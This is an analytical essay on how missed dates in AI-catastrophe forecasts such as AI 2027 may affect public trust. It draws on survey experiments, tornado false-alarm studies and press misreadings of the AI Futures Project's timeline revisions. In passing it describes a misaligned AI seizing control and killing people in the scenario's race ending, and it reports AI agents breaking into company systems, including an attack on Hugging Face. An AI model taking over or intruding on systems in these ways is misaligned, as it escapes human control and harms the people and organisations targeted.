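On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He summarised the case for danger in about 13 minutes, spent 35 minutes answering counterarguments from the physicist Greg Kestin, and then took audience questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers 89 people gave before and after the event when asked how likely AI was to cause extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, if companies carried on largely unimpeded.

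The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, but this makes the change look bigger than it was, because people had to choose between broad ranges. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 didn't change their answer, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject before, 9 became more worried and none became less worried. Of the 10 who called themselves experts, 2 became less worried and none became more worried.

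The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title and was already far more worried than most. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023, without the condition about unimpeded companies, gave a median estimate of 5%. The study had no control group, and some people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, who co-wrote the study. Still, it suggests that an explicit case for the danger, made in person and challenged on the spot, can raise some newcomers' estimates. Kestin and Soares measured belief straight after the event, so nobody knows how long the change lasted.

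If vivid dates drove people's concern about AI, an earlier date should worry them more. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested this in a survey of 2,440 American adults, which ScienceBlog dates to March 2024. The survey was about losing jobs to "transformative AI", not about extinction. According to UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), one group read no forecast, and the others read that the job losses would come in 2026, in 2030 or in 2060.

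Forecasts with earlier dates generally didn't make people more concerned about losing jobs, or more willing to support a basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. Together, the three groups that read a forecast were somewhat more concerned than the group that didn't, but they wanted the same policies. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, participants who read about rapid AI development predicted that automation might come somewhat sooner, but their economic outlook hardly changed.

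Hearing that AI would threaten jobs thus had more effect than hearing when. If the same is true of extinction, people's worry may depend less on the date than critics of *AI 2027* suppose, and most of it might remain after the date passes. But reading a forecast for 2060 is different from learning that a forecast for 2026 was wrong. None of the participants had seen the forecast fail, so the experiment could not measure any resulting loss of trust in the forecasters.

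Warnings of extinction may also have little effect. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns built on existential risk haven't produced lasting public action because people avoid thinking about death, find exponential growth hard to grasp and see no connection to their own lives. They report that concern rises when messages deal with nearer harms to jobs, relationships and mental health. Several of them work for organisations that want to mobilise the public, so they have experience of what fails but also an interest in which message is used.

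Much of the public's concern is older than *AI 2027*. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) found that Americans felt more threatened by AI in 2023 than in 2021, and that many supported slowing the technology down. In 2023, according to *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, the American public already seemed to expect general and superhuman AI soon, though respondents had to decide for themselves what those terms meant. By contrast, many of the 1,026 Swedish adults in a 2024 survey reported in *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025) thought superintelligent machines beyond human control were more than 20 years away.

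None of these people had read *AI 2027*, so the scenario's failure can't directly remove their reasons for worrying. But their worry doesn't necessarily mean they believe the general argument. A person who tells a pollster that AI is a threat may be thinking of deepfakes. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI* warns that attitudes to AI have many sides and that "AI" is a varied and shifting idea.

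### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

Critics of the general argument often say it distracts from harms that AI is already causing. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop discussing "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. If they were right, a vivid extinction story would do some damage even if its date proved correct.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments conducted between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Hoes and Gilardi set out their hypotheses before collecting the data. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions about catastrophic risks, present problems such as bias and misinformation, or the benefits of AI, depending on their group. A control group read none.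 To keep the style constant, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times*.

Headlines about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale in the third experiment, the rating rose by 0.31. That rise could have been due to chance once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they ran. People thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than catastrophe, and more likely to cause them, whatever they had read.

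The catastrophic headlines had mixed effects on concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, they slightly raised people's belief that AI could cause such harms. The best evidence for the critics comes from the second experiment, in which people who had read the headlines expected immediate harms to have less impact, by 0.42 points out of ten, though this result fell just short of significance after correction. The same people also thought immediate harms somewhat more likely, but that increase wasn't significant after correction either. Neither effect reappeared in the larger third experiment.

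Hoes and Gilardi therefore found no consistent sign of distraction. Their sympathies don't seem to explain the result. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* points out that Hoes announced it in a post that called the catastrophic risks "sci-fi doom". The result applies to what members of the public believe a few minutes after reading headlines. Ministers have limited time and newspapers have limited space, so either could still neglect present harms in favour of distant ones even if most voters worried about both. *Attention on existential risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that this probably hasn't happened, but an experiment with headlines can't show whether it has.

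### The missing experiment

Research on conjunctions and imagined events gives good reason to think that detail can inflate belief in a scenario, but not that readers will abandon the general claim when the scenario fails. A reader might have believed the claim before, might have found reasons in the scenario that don't depend on its date, or might not connect the two. Some readers do merge the scenario with the general claim. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, treats *AI 2027* and Yudkowsky and Soares's book as both asserting that superintelligence will almost certainly destroy humanity or make it obsolete within the next decade, although Yudkowsky and Soares set no date.

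The rules of probability also can't predict how readers will revise their beliefs. Tversky and Kahneman point out that people whose estimates break the conjunction rule can't be expected to follow more complicated rules, such as the one for updating a belief on new evidence. Someone who thinks the race ending is more likely than catastrophe in general has no consistent set of beliefs to update. If a date in the scenario is missed, such a reader could lower their estimate of the general risk too much or not at all.

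An experiment could test how an argument's form affects people's estimates of AI risk. Researchers would randomly assign participants to read the general argument without a date, a scenario with dates, the same scenario without dates, or an unrelated text. The first three texts would need to contain the same evidence, so that any difference in the estimates came from the form. Participants would then estimate the chance that superintelligence arrives by the stated date, that events roughly follow the plot, and that AI ever causes an existential catastrophe. Some should answer only one of these questions, because seeing them together may remind people that a scenario can't be more likely than its ending.

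The second stage would take place after the date had passed. Before the date, half the participants would say what they would believe about catastrophe if superintelligence hadn't arrived by then. Suppose a reader says her estimate would fall from 20% to 17%. If it actually falls to 5%, her belief in the general claim has weakened much more than she had thought reasonable. If this happens more among people who read the dated scenario than among those who read the argument or the undated scenario, the dates are responsible. Researchers could also give participants different reasons for the miss, such as a war or a failure of AI to speed up research, to see whether participants distinguish between these reasons.

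The study would need about 870 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the scenario's advantage over the argument, if that advantage were as small as the average that O'Keefe and Hoeken found for stories. It would have to recruit more than that, because many would drop out before the second stage. A scenario with a milestone only a few months away would give a quicker answer, but *AI 2027* already has many readers and its date is close. Researchers who want to use it need to record what its readers believe before the end of 2027, because people who are asked only afterwards may misremember what they expected.

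## What false alarms do to trust

Nobody can yet observe how the public will react if 2027 passes without the predicted events, but researchers have studied whether false weather warnings make people less likely to trust or act on later ones, a pattern called the cry-wolf effect. If the effect is large, a missed date could make people ignore later warnings about AI, even better-argued ones.

### Tornadoes and icy roads

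Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) report in *Cry Wolf Effect?* that about three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) studied tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 and found that more people died in areas where a larger share of the warnings had been false. When that share rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much areas typically differ), expected deaths rose by 12–29% and injuries by 14–32%.

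Simmons and Sutter controlled for the strength of the tornadoes and for how early each warning came. But they counted casualties and didn't observe what people did when they heard a warning, so some other difference between the areas could explain part of the result.

An experiment can rule out such differences. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, had people decide whether to salt a town's roads, using a temperature forecast and advice from a computer program. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, gives detailed results for an experiment of this kind, in which 354 students each made decisions for 60 nights. Salting cost $1,000 a night, and a freeze on unsalted roads cost $5,000. Salting was therefore worthwhile whenever the chance of freezing was above 1,000/5,000, or 20%.

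For different groups, the program advised salting at different chances of freezing. The roads froze on 18 of the 60 nights.

| Program advised salt when the chance of freezing was at least | False alarms, as a share of its warnings | Freezes it missed | Average trust, from 1 to 6 | How much more often students' choices matched the advice than those of students who never saw it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
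| 10% | 68% | 0 | 2.33 | 5% |
| 20% | 64% | 2 | 2.63 | 16% |
| 30% | 60% | 6 | 2.74 | 17% |
| 40% | 53% | 11 | 2.76 | 0% |

Students trusted the program more when it gave fewer false alarms, but by less than half a point on a six-point scale. The program with the fewest false alarms also missed most of the freezes, and its advice had no effect on average. People who warn of danger can't regain the public's trust just by warning less often.

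Students who saw the chance of freezing next to the advice made better decisions and had higher average trust than students who saw the advice alone (2.74 compared with 2.49). This is a good reason to attach a probability to any date for dangerous AI. *AI 2027* gave its authors' later medians in a footnote, which is much easier to miss than a number beside every forecast.

The results also show that a good warning system can be wrong most of the time. The best threshold was 20%, because an unsalted freeze cost five times as much as the salt, and the program that used it gave false alarms 64% of the time. Human extinction would be a far greater loss, so even a warning that is probably false could be worth heeding. But this defence needs a roughly correct probability, because without one it would excuse any alarm.

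Lim and colleagues found less sign of a cry-wolf effect. In 2016 they surveyed more than 4,000 adults in the south-eastern United States and compared the answers with weather records. About 87% of tornado warnings in the respondents' counties over five years had been false. Respondents guessed 39% on average, and their guesses had no relation to the true figure for their county. The true figure also didn't predict whether respondents reported taking shelter or other precautions, though the estimates were too imprecise to exclude a modest effect.

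People who believed that false alarms were common were slightly more likely to say they had taken precautions. Lim and colleagues call this puzzling. One possible explanation is that people who pay close attention to warnings both notice the false ones and act on the rest. When asked how they would respond to a false alarm, 58% said they would be more likely to listen to the next warning and follow directions, while 44% said they would be more critical of it. They reported feeling mainly relief and gratitude, and no more anger than during the warning itself.

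This survey relied on people's own accounts of what they did, and it covered a single region. Lim and colleagues also cite a 2015 survey by Trainor and colleagues, which found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take precautions. The studies suggest that false alarms somewhat reduce people's response in some circumstances. None found that people stopped responding altogether, as the villagers do in the fable.

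### Predictions that can only fail

Tornado forecasters also have successes. They issue warnings for about seven in ten confirmed tornadoes, and people who have seen a town destroyed know that some warnings are true. A forecast of the end of civilisation can't earn trust this way. Rode and Fischbeck (2021) point out in *Apocalypse now?* that such forecasts "are observed only in their failure", because nobody would be left to record a success.

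Rode and Fischbeck collected 79 predictions of climate apocalypse made since the first Earth Day in 1970. *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (Michie, 2021) reports that 48 of them had expired by the end of 2020, and that Fischbeck complained that all 48 were wrong and that many had given a date with no mention of uncertainty. Rode and Fischbeck also found that scientists mentioned uncertainty far more often than other people, but that forecasts mentioning it had a smaller presence online. The public therefore mostly encounters the overconfident ones.

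This resembles what happened to *AI 2027*, whose title reached far more people than its footnote did. But the 48 failures don't refute climate science, because carbon dioxide warms the planet regardless of anyone's predictions, and researchers can measure the warming. Dismissing the general argument about AI because of a missed date would be a similar mistake, though that argument has much less direct evidence than climate science.

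A record of failed warnings is still informative. Suppose ten independent dangers each had a 10% chance of destroying civilisation. Civilisation would have a 35% chance of surviving all ten, and the survivors would see ten failed warnings even though every warning had been reasonable. If each danger had a 90% chance instead, the chance of survival would be one in ten billion. So repeated failures count heavily against people who were nearly certain, and much less against people who gave a modest probability.

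A false alarm about AI can also do people much more harm than one about a tornado. Someone who shelters in a bathroom loses perhaps half an hour and is mostly relieved when nothing happens. But people who decide not to have children because they expect the world to end by 2030 may resent the warning in 2035. Researchers who study tornado warnings haven't measured that kind of resentment, which could make the loss of trust larger than their results suggest.

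Many AI forecasts, however, are more like weather forecasts than prophecies. *AI 2027* predicts revenue, benchmark scores and the arrival of a superhuman coder, all of which people will be around to check. Rode and Fischbeck recommend that climate forecasters regularly make smaller, shorter-term predictions so that the public can judge how reliable they are. The *AI 2027* team has begun to do this by grading its own scenario.

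### The charge against AI warnings

Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist, said at the newspaper's DealBook Summit in late 2024 that AI safety advocates had a "crying wolf problem". He said people were starting to discount the advocates' predictions because "systems keep being released and keep not ending the world."

Around the same time, a writer who shares the advocates' worries looked for false alarms by asking on Twitter for any specific prediction of an AI catastrophe that had already failed. The writer received none that qualified. Fewer than 10,000 people saw the request, and many of them probably sympathised with the writer, so the lack of examples doesn't prove that no such prediction exists. But the critics whose accusations the writer had collected didn't cite one either.

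Some of the usual examples of false alarms are poor ones. OpenAI delayed the release of its language model GPT-2 in 2019 because it feared misinformation and other misuse, not extinction. Critics have accused Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, of raising false alarms, but in 2023 he predicted that AI smarter than people would arrive in five to twenty years, a range that doesn't end until 2043.

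The critics have a better case against some proposals for regulation. In 2023 The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, proposed strict rules for models that it thought could pose an existential risk if they were seriously misaligned. Its lowest threshold was 10²³ calculations in training, and Meta had already released a model above it. The rules were meant as a precaution, like a law requiring fire exits, rather than a prediction. But someone who hears that a model might threaten humanity, and then sees millions of people use similar models to write emails, will understandably remember a false alarm.

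Refusing to give dates protects a writer from this charge. Yudkowsky gives none, so no year without a disaster can show that he was wrong. But readers may reasonably distrust a warning that its author can postpone for ever, even though a real danger could also be impossible to date. The writer who looked for failed predictions, by contrast, accepted that it will be fair to say the movement cried wolf if AI able to disempower humanity hasn't appeared within ten years at most.

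### Waiting for 2028

A few months later, *AI 2027* gave critics a specific year to watch. In June 2025 Valentine, a longtime member of the community around the website LessWrong, proposed in *Consider chilling out in 2028* that people "pause and seriously reconsider the focus on doom" if the situation in January 2028 feels basically the same as it did when he wrote. He compared this to a stop-loss order, an instruction to sell a share if its price falls to a set level. Investors give the order in advance because it is hard to admit a mistake while losing money.

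Valentine accepted that AI could be dangerous, but he suspected that people's fear came partly from something other than the evidence, perhaps old distress that they projected onto the world. He suspected that the community would therefore keep feeling that disaster was imminent, whatever happened. He admitted that this would be hard to disprove. He also saw that people could explain away a quiet 2027 by saying that *AI 2027* had prevented its own predictions from coming true.

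Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that 2028 was the wrong year for such a test. Most people he knew with fairly short timelines thought 2032–2037 most likely, so by his rough estimate the plan made no sense under about 80% of the forecasts people had put on record. But he also expected many people to come away believing that the community had confidently predicted an early date, and "social conflict" to follow. He thought the attention to early dates was partly justified, since a danger that may arrive soon needs action first. He also wanted somebody to write scenarios like *AI 2027* with later dates.

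Habryka's reply defends the forecasters well but doesn't help the public much. Another commenter pointed out that an outsider who had seen *AI 2027*, its animated website and a YouTube video about it would naturally take 2027–2029 to be the usual forecast. If those years pass without the predicted events, she will have learned that the predictions that reach ordinary people are unreliable, and she will have good reason to trust the next viral forecast less. She will have learned little about the forecasts she never saw.

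Valentine asked whether the authors had really believed their date or had picked one close enough to frighten people, which he said would be crying wolf. Kokotajlo answered, "Yes, I honestly thought the timeline was that short." By then he gave a 50% chance by the end of 2028, about a year later than his estimate from the previous year. He added that the team had finished its draft in December 2024 and that he had mentioned his slightly longer timelines in interviews, including one with Roose.

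Kokotajlo's answer is a good reason not to accuse him of lying like the boy in the fable, but it doesn't protect his audience's trust. Students trusted the salting program less when more of its warnings were false, even though those warnings weren't lies.

Valentine doubted that stating a probability would help. He thinks most people take a 10% chance of disaster to mean either that it won't happen or that it will. He expected the public either to forget *AI 2027* by 2028 or to use its failure to dismiss other predictions. LeClerc's students did better with probabilities than Valentine would expect. But unlike people who read forecasts of superintelligence, they got practice, because they saw a new probability every night and soon learned whether the roads had frozen.

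By late 2026, Valentine's condition already looked unlikely to be met. AI agents had broken into a company's systems, and METR had found signs that AI was speeding up AI research, so the situation no longer felt as it had in June 2025. These events don't settle whether distress was driving the warnings, because Valentine had expected the situation to look increasingly dire in any case. He had asked what people would observe by 2028 if distress was the cause, and got few direct answers. One commenter pointed out that a lack of change would be little evidence about the danger itself.

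### The argument from earlier dooms

In *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (Palladium, 2026), Ben Landau-Taylor, who writes about industry and society, puts AI at the end of a century of failed predictions of catastrophe. After the First World War, politicians and writers expected the next war to wipe out civilisation. Later generations feared radioactive fallout, famine caused by overpopulation, exhausted resources, nuclear winter and a planet too hot to live on.

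He thinks the popular fears develop in much the same way. Intellectuals describe something that would destroy civilisation if it went far enough. Some then give a vivid account of how this could happen within a decade or two, with careful caveats that journalists, activists and novelists leave out. The public waits twenty or thirty years for the apocalypse and then loses interest, usually even though no one has refuted the original argument.

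Landau-Taylor agrees that the failure of the vivid scenarios may have little logical bearing on the abstract case, but he writes that "few people make the distinction". He thinks people are partly justified in not making it, because the careful thinkers are generally happy to lend their authority to the popular versions. This is the most direct claim available about how a missed date would affect public belief in the general argument, but it is a historian's impression, and he offers no surveys that tracked people's beliefs as the deadlines passed.

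His account also implies that one missed date would do limited damage. Fear of AI became popular after ChatGPT appeared in 2022, so if it lasts twenty or thirty years, it will last until at least 2042. In his other examples, people lost faith only after many predictions had failed. If he is right, a failed prediction for 2027 would be an early disappointment in a long series, and most of the public would still be worried in 2028.

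Other people use the same history to argue that AI is safe. The investor Sarah Guo, speaking at the same summit as Roose, said that everything from trains to electricity had once seemed like the end of the world. Her examples are weaker evidence than she suggested. Victorian doctors feared that the motion of trains could drive passengers mad, and New Yorkers feared electric wires after several people died, but neither group expected humanity to die out. When a man in Hawaii sued in 2008 to stop a particle accelerator, fearing it would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth, physicists explained why it couldn't, but no comparable group of experts has reassured the public about superintelligence.

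Scott Alexander discussed this kind of reasoning on his blog in 2024 as the "coffeepocalypse" argument: people once had fears about coffee that came to nothing, so fears about AI will come to nothing too. He objected that people have also worried about things that did happen, so an example of a false fear can't show whether fears about AI are false too.

A long list of examples is better evidence than one, because it gives a rough base rate. Laplace's rule of succession, an old formula for this situation, starts by treating every possible rate of success as equally likely. After *n* failures and no successes, it puts the chance that the next prediction comes true at

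1/(*n* + 2).

After the 48 expired climate predictions, that gives 2%. This shows that even when every past prediction has failed, the remaining chance would be alarming if the outcome were extinction. The number isn't an estimate of the risk from AI, since the predictions overlapped a good deal and so amount to fewer than 48 separate tests, and nobody would have survived to record one that came true. But the record is a good reason to start with a low probability and ask for strong arguments before raising it.

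Some predictions also failed because people acted on them. Landau-Taylor says that air scrubbers, waste treatment and the laws that required them ended much of the pollution that people feared in the 1970s. Few computers failed on 1 January 2000 because programmers had spent more than a decade correcting software that stored years as two digits, but many people concluded that the "Y2K bug" had been a false alarm. If AI companies or governments prevent a disaster, the public may draw the same conclusion. But anyone who claims that a warning prevented a disaster needs evidence. Programmers could point to the code they had fixed, and someone who says that *AI 2027* prevented the outcome it described would have to show which decisions it changed.

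A prediction of doom can also be wrong about the end of the world but right about much else. In 1932 the British statesman Stanley Baldwin warned that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, mainly through aerial bombing. The war came seven years later. Civilisation survived, but Landau-Taylor estimates that the war killed about 7% of Europe's people.

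## How journalists, officials and scholars read AI 2027

Landau-Taylor thinks few people separate a vivid scenario from the argument behind it, but he bases this on his impression of older scares. Journalists, officials and scholars have published their interpretations of *AI 2027*, so his view can be examined more closely by comparing those interpretations with the text. These cases were selected rather than randomly sampled, so they can show how educated readers come to confuse the argument with the date, but not how many do.

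In the scenario, superintelligence arrives in December 2027, and in one of the two endings AI kills nearly everyone in mid-2030. The authors never forecast that AI would destroy humanity in 2027. Lifland told AXRP that when they wrote the story, many of them thought it about 50% likely that a misaligned AI would kill all humans. His own estimate is below 50%, since it would take very little for such an AI to keep people alive. He places the point of no return in late 2027, when people lose any real chance of regaining control, and says the team had no strong view about how long the AI would then wait before killing people. Losing control for good would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died.

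### A delay to the end of the world

The timeline model that the AI Futures Project published at the end of December 2025 included no date for human extinction. The Guardian nevertheless reported on it in January under the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity", and opened its report by saying that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". The Irish Examiner also ran the report, under the title *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*.

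The reporter was more careful in the rest of the report, noting that 2027 had been a "most likely" guess, that some of the team had longer timelines, that extinction was "one possible ending", and that the new forecast had no date for it. Someone who reads to the end can work out that there was no date of destruction to delay, which isn't clear from the headline alone.

The business magazine Inc went much further. A repost of its article, *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026), begins by saying that Kokotajlo "predicted the end of the world would happen in April 2027". In the scenario, April 2027 falls between the superhuman coder and the superhuman AI researcher, and nobody dies for another three years. The mistake may have come from the scenario's publication date, April 2025. Inc also reported, as if it were a retreat, that Kokotajlo now didn't know whether or when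 AI would destroy humanity, but he and his co-authors hadn't claimed to know that.

Other outlets rewrote these reports and added errors. The Guardian had written that the AI kills everyone "by mid-2030". The Romanian channel Antena 3, which credits the Guardian, and the Irish trade site TechCentral.ie both changed this to the middle of the 2030s. Antena 3's headline was *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând* ("The end comes later, AI will no longer destroy the world soon"). Croatia's tportal kept the right year but asked in its headline, *AI apokalipsa se odgađa?*, whether the AI apocalypse had been postponed. In the United States, eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) called Kokotajlo a "Doomsayer" who was rethinking "the Timeline for Humanity's End".

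In these headlines, only the date of the catastrophe changes. The Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın eski uzmanından itiraf* treated the new date as evidence about the danger itself. It called the revision a confession and concluded that the frightening possibility of AI wiping out humanity seemed, for now, to be stuck on the modern world's bureaucracy and technical obstacles. It also reported that for many researchers AGI was turning into science fiction. In the Guardian's report, Henry Papadatos, who runs the French nonprofit SaferAI, had said almost the opposite, that the term "AGI" means less than it did because present systems are already quite general.

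Such headlines outnumber the journalists who misread the scenario. Several of these articles translate or summarize the Guardian's report, and Ekko Noticias' *Un experto en IA predijo que la IA acabaría con la humanidad* is a Spanish version of Inc's. Their writers may not have read *AI 2027* itself.

Some journalists distinguished the argument from the date. The Austrian trade magazine Industriemagazin described *AI 2027* as a detailed scenario, not a certain prediction. It covered both endings and explained that 2027 had been the most likely single year, while the authors' median estimates were later. Its account was accurate even though it called the race ending extreme and speculative.

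### An expert who rejected the date

In The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*, Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, didn't accept the scenario's timeline but thought it started useful discussions. He said AI could be the last technology humanity ever builds if people fail to work out how to align it and make it safe, but that how soon this might happen and how likely it is are open questions. He worried most about gradual disempowerment, as people rely on AI first to draft an email and later to write and send it according to the AI's own values.

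Barez kept the general concern but rejected the dates, and he preferred a version of the danger that needs no sudden takeover. His claim that "nobody really disagrees" among experts is too strong, because several of the critics in earlier sections doubt that even a badly aligned AI could wipe out humanity. But he separated the general concern from the dates about as clearly as a newspaper interview allows.

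The full headline was "AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns in ‘doom timeline’". It attached the expert's undated warning to the timeline he had just rejected. A reader who later learned that the timeline was wrong would naturally assume that the warning was wrong too. In this case the confusion came from an editor, since neither the scenario nor the expert had connected the warning to the timeline.

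Malcolm Murray, an author of the *International AI Safety Report*, also spoke only about timing. He told the Guardian that people were starting to realise how much the inertia of the real world "will delay complete societal change".

In December 2025 MIT Technology Review published interviews with people worried about AI, who had likewise stayed concerned as expectations about the date moved later. Their answers show that people who know the argument well naturally distinguish the concern from the date. The answers are weaker evidence that the concern is justified, because someone who would never give it up would have answered the same way.

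### What the authors corrected

Kokotajlo and his co-authors had tried to prevent this confusion. On 22 November 2025, about six weeks before the Guardian's report, they added a note to the introduction of *AI 2027* that begins by saying they "don't know exactly when AGI will be built". The Guardian's careful sentence about a "most likely" guess matches that note, but the newspaper still ran its headline.

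On 27 January 2026 the AI Futures Project published a longer correction, *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. It sorts the mistakes into three kinds and names the outlets that made each.

| Outlet | Implied that the team had been confident of 2027 | Compared the old most likely year with a new estimate of another kind | Took Lifland's numbers for Kokotajlo's |
|---|---|---|---|
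| The Guardian | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Daily Mirror | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The Independent | No | Yes | Yes |
| Washington Post | No | Yes | Yes |
| Inc | Yes | No | No |

The mistake in the middle column is easy to make. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, and spreads the other 50% thinly over later years. Her most likely year is 2027, but her median is the end of 2029. A journalist who reports the most likely year first and the median a year later will announce a delay of more than two years, although the forecast hasn't changed.

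The team had pushed back its forecasts, but by less than the newspapers suggested. According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from 2028 to December 2030 between April 2025 and January 2026, and Lifland's from 2031 to January 2035. These are delays of roughly two and a half to three and a half years. A newspaper reader who compared the scenario's date for superintelligence, December 2027, with the new figure of 2034 would have seen a delay of more than six years. Some time after the January reports, Lifland told AXRP that Kokotajlo still gave AGI about a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027.

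The newspapers also mixed up the order of events. The Independent presented a November post by Kokotajlo as his explanation of the December revision. In the post, written before the new model came out, he said that things were going "somewhat slower" than the scenario.

The team admitted some responsibility. It hadn't reported its old medians or its new most likely year very prominently, and its website had shown Lifland's numbers by default. A label beside the graphs identified them as his, but journalists attributed them to Kokotajlo, who is better known. The team changed the default to Kokotajlo's numbers.

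All three kinds of mistake concern the forecast of when AI will reach a certain level. The Guardian made a different mistake in its headline, which presented a revised forecast about coding as a revised date for extinction. A journalist could have accepted every correction on the list and still written that the predicted date of extinction had moved back three years.

The list also can't serve as a survey of the coverage, because the team drew it up from articles it considered wrong and has an interest in how the press describes its work. A systematic study would collect every report on the revision, including the accurate ones, and count a report and its rewrites as one reading. It would record whether the headline gave a date for extinction and whether the article mentioned the second ending. Until someone does this, nobody can say what percentage of the coverage was confused.

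### Officials

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, many people found it less impressive than they had expected. David Sacks, who led AI policy at the White House, and Sriram Krishnan, a senior adviser there, declared that the warnings had been wrong.

GPT-5's disappointing release in August 2025 was broadly consistent with *AI 2027*. The scenario's chapter on mid-2025, "Stumbling Agents", describes AI agents that are "impressive in theory" but unreliable. People share stories of tasks the agents have bungled, and the best agents cost hundreds of dollars a month. The AI that transforms research doesn't arrive until 2027. The officials had a point to the extent that GPT-5 was some evidence of slower progress than the scenario required. Kokotajlo and colleagues later concluded that progress in 2025 had been slower than that.

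If they meant that the danger had gone away, GPT-5 couldn't have shown that, because the general argument concerns AI far more capable than people, and everyone agreed that GPT-5 was not that capable. People could learn something about the speed of progress from GPT-5 falling short of superintelligence, but almost nothing about what a superintelligence would do.

METR's report on Anthropic and the team's return to 2027 later weakened the officials' position on timing, making it hard to maintain that rapid progress had been ruled out fifteen months earlier. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents also made worries about control harder to dismiss. These events don't prove that the warnings of extinction are right, but they show that the officials treated an open question as settled.

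According to the Irish Examiner, JD Vance, the American vice-president, "appeared to reference" *AI 2027* when he discussed the AI arms race with China in a May 2025 interview. According to Ekko Noticias's version of Inc's article, he had supposedly read it and then urged Pope Leo XIV to exercise international leadership so that the world could avoid the outcomes it described. Neither account quotes him, so it is unclear from them whether he believed the dates or thought that AI would probably end in catastrophe.

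The accounts do suggest that he took something else from the scenario, a worry about the race with China. That race is a large part of the plot, and a politician can worry about it without a view on superintelligence in 2027 or extinction in 2030. He could conclude from it either that racing is dangerous or that America must go faster. In the race ending, fear of China persuades the committee to keep using a model it has reason to distrust, but a reader who stops before that point might draw only the second conclusion.

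Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of neuroscience at New York University, thinks the scenario had a harmful influence on officials. The Marketing AI Institute reports that he claimed victory when its authors moved their dates to around 2030, and lamented that the United States had built its national policy around a flawed timeline. But two White House advisers rejected the warnings in August 2025, which is difficult to reconcile with his view. A government can also want to beat China in AI for commercial and military reasons unrelated to *AI 2027*.

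The authors kept their access to politicians after the revisions. On 30 September 2026, before the forecast returned to 2027, Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee whose remit includes disaster management, as the AI Futures Project announced on its blog.

### Scholars

Marcus's own criticism was mainly about the plot and the date. He called *AI 2027* a "work of fiction" and some of its conclusions "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo", and he had argued from the start that its doomsday wouldn't come by 2027. But he claimed victory more than a year before the end of 2027, based on a changed forecast, which doesn't settle what will happen.

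El Louadi, who teaches at the University of Tunis, made the more serious mistake in the abstract of a manuscript dated 30 November 2025. He wrote that *AI 2027* and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* both assert that superintelligence "will almost certainly destroy or render humanity obsolete within the next decade". The near-certainty comes only from the second work, by Yudkowsky and Soares, who apply it if somebody builds superintelligence with present methods and decline to say when that might be. The decade is closer to *AI 2027*, which opens by predicting that superhuman AI will have an enormous impact "over the next decade". But *AI 2027* includes an ending in which humanity flourishes, and many of its authors thought that even a misaligned AI might well leave people alive.

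The word "obsolete" gives him a partial defence, though the book would still lack a date. In the slowdown ending, people survive, but AI does most of the work and a very small group controls the AI, which some readers would call obsolescence.

His paper is more accurate after the abstract. In a table comparing the two works, he gives the thesis of *AI 2027* as superhuman AI "likely by 2027" with catastrophic risk imminent, and the book's thesis as the undated claim that any superhuman AI will inevitably kill humanity. Anyone who reads only the abstract, as most people do with most papers, will miss this distinction.

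Unlike many of the journalists, El Louadi also examines the argument itself. He takes Good's intelligence explosion, Bostrom's superintelligence and lethal misalignment one at a time and argues that nobody had observed any of them by 2025. He points out that humans had designed every major advance in AI's architecture since 2023, and that companies were spending far more on research each year for smaller gains on a standard test. These objections challenge the mechanism, so moving the scenario to a later date wouldn't answer them.

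His conclusion still depends partly on timing. He recommends assigning a low probability to near-term catastrophe, and concedes that data up to 2025 don't rule out a later acceleration. But he also calls the whole thesis an ideological distraction from the power of a few companies, a much stronger claim than that nothing has happened yet. METR has since found signs of an acceleration that began around October 2025, the month before he finished the paper. If METR is right, his claim that the data showed no turning point was out of date almost at once, though an acceleration in which people still do much of the research falls well short of the runaway process he was looking for.

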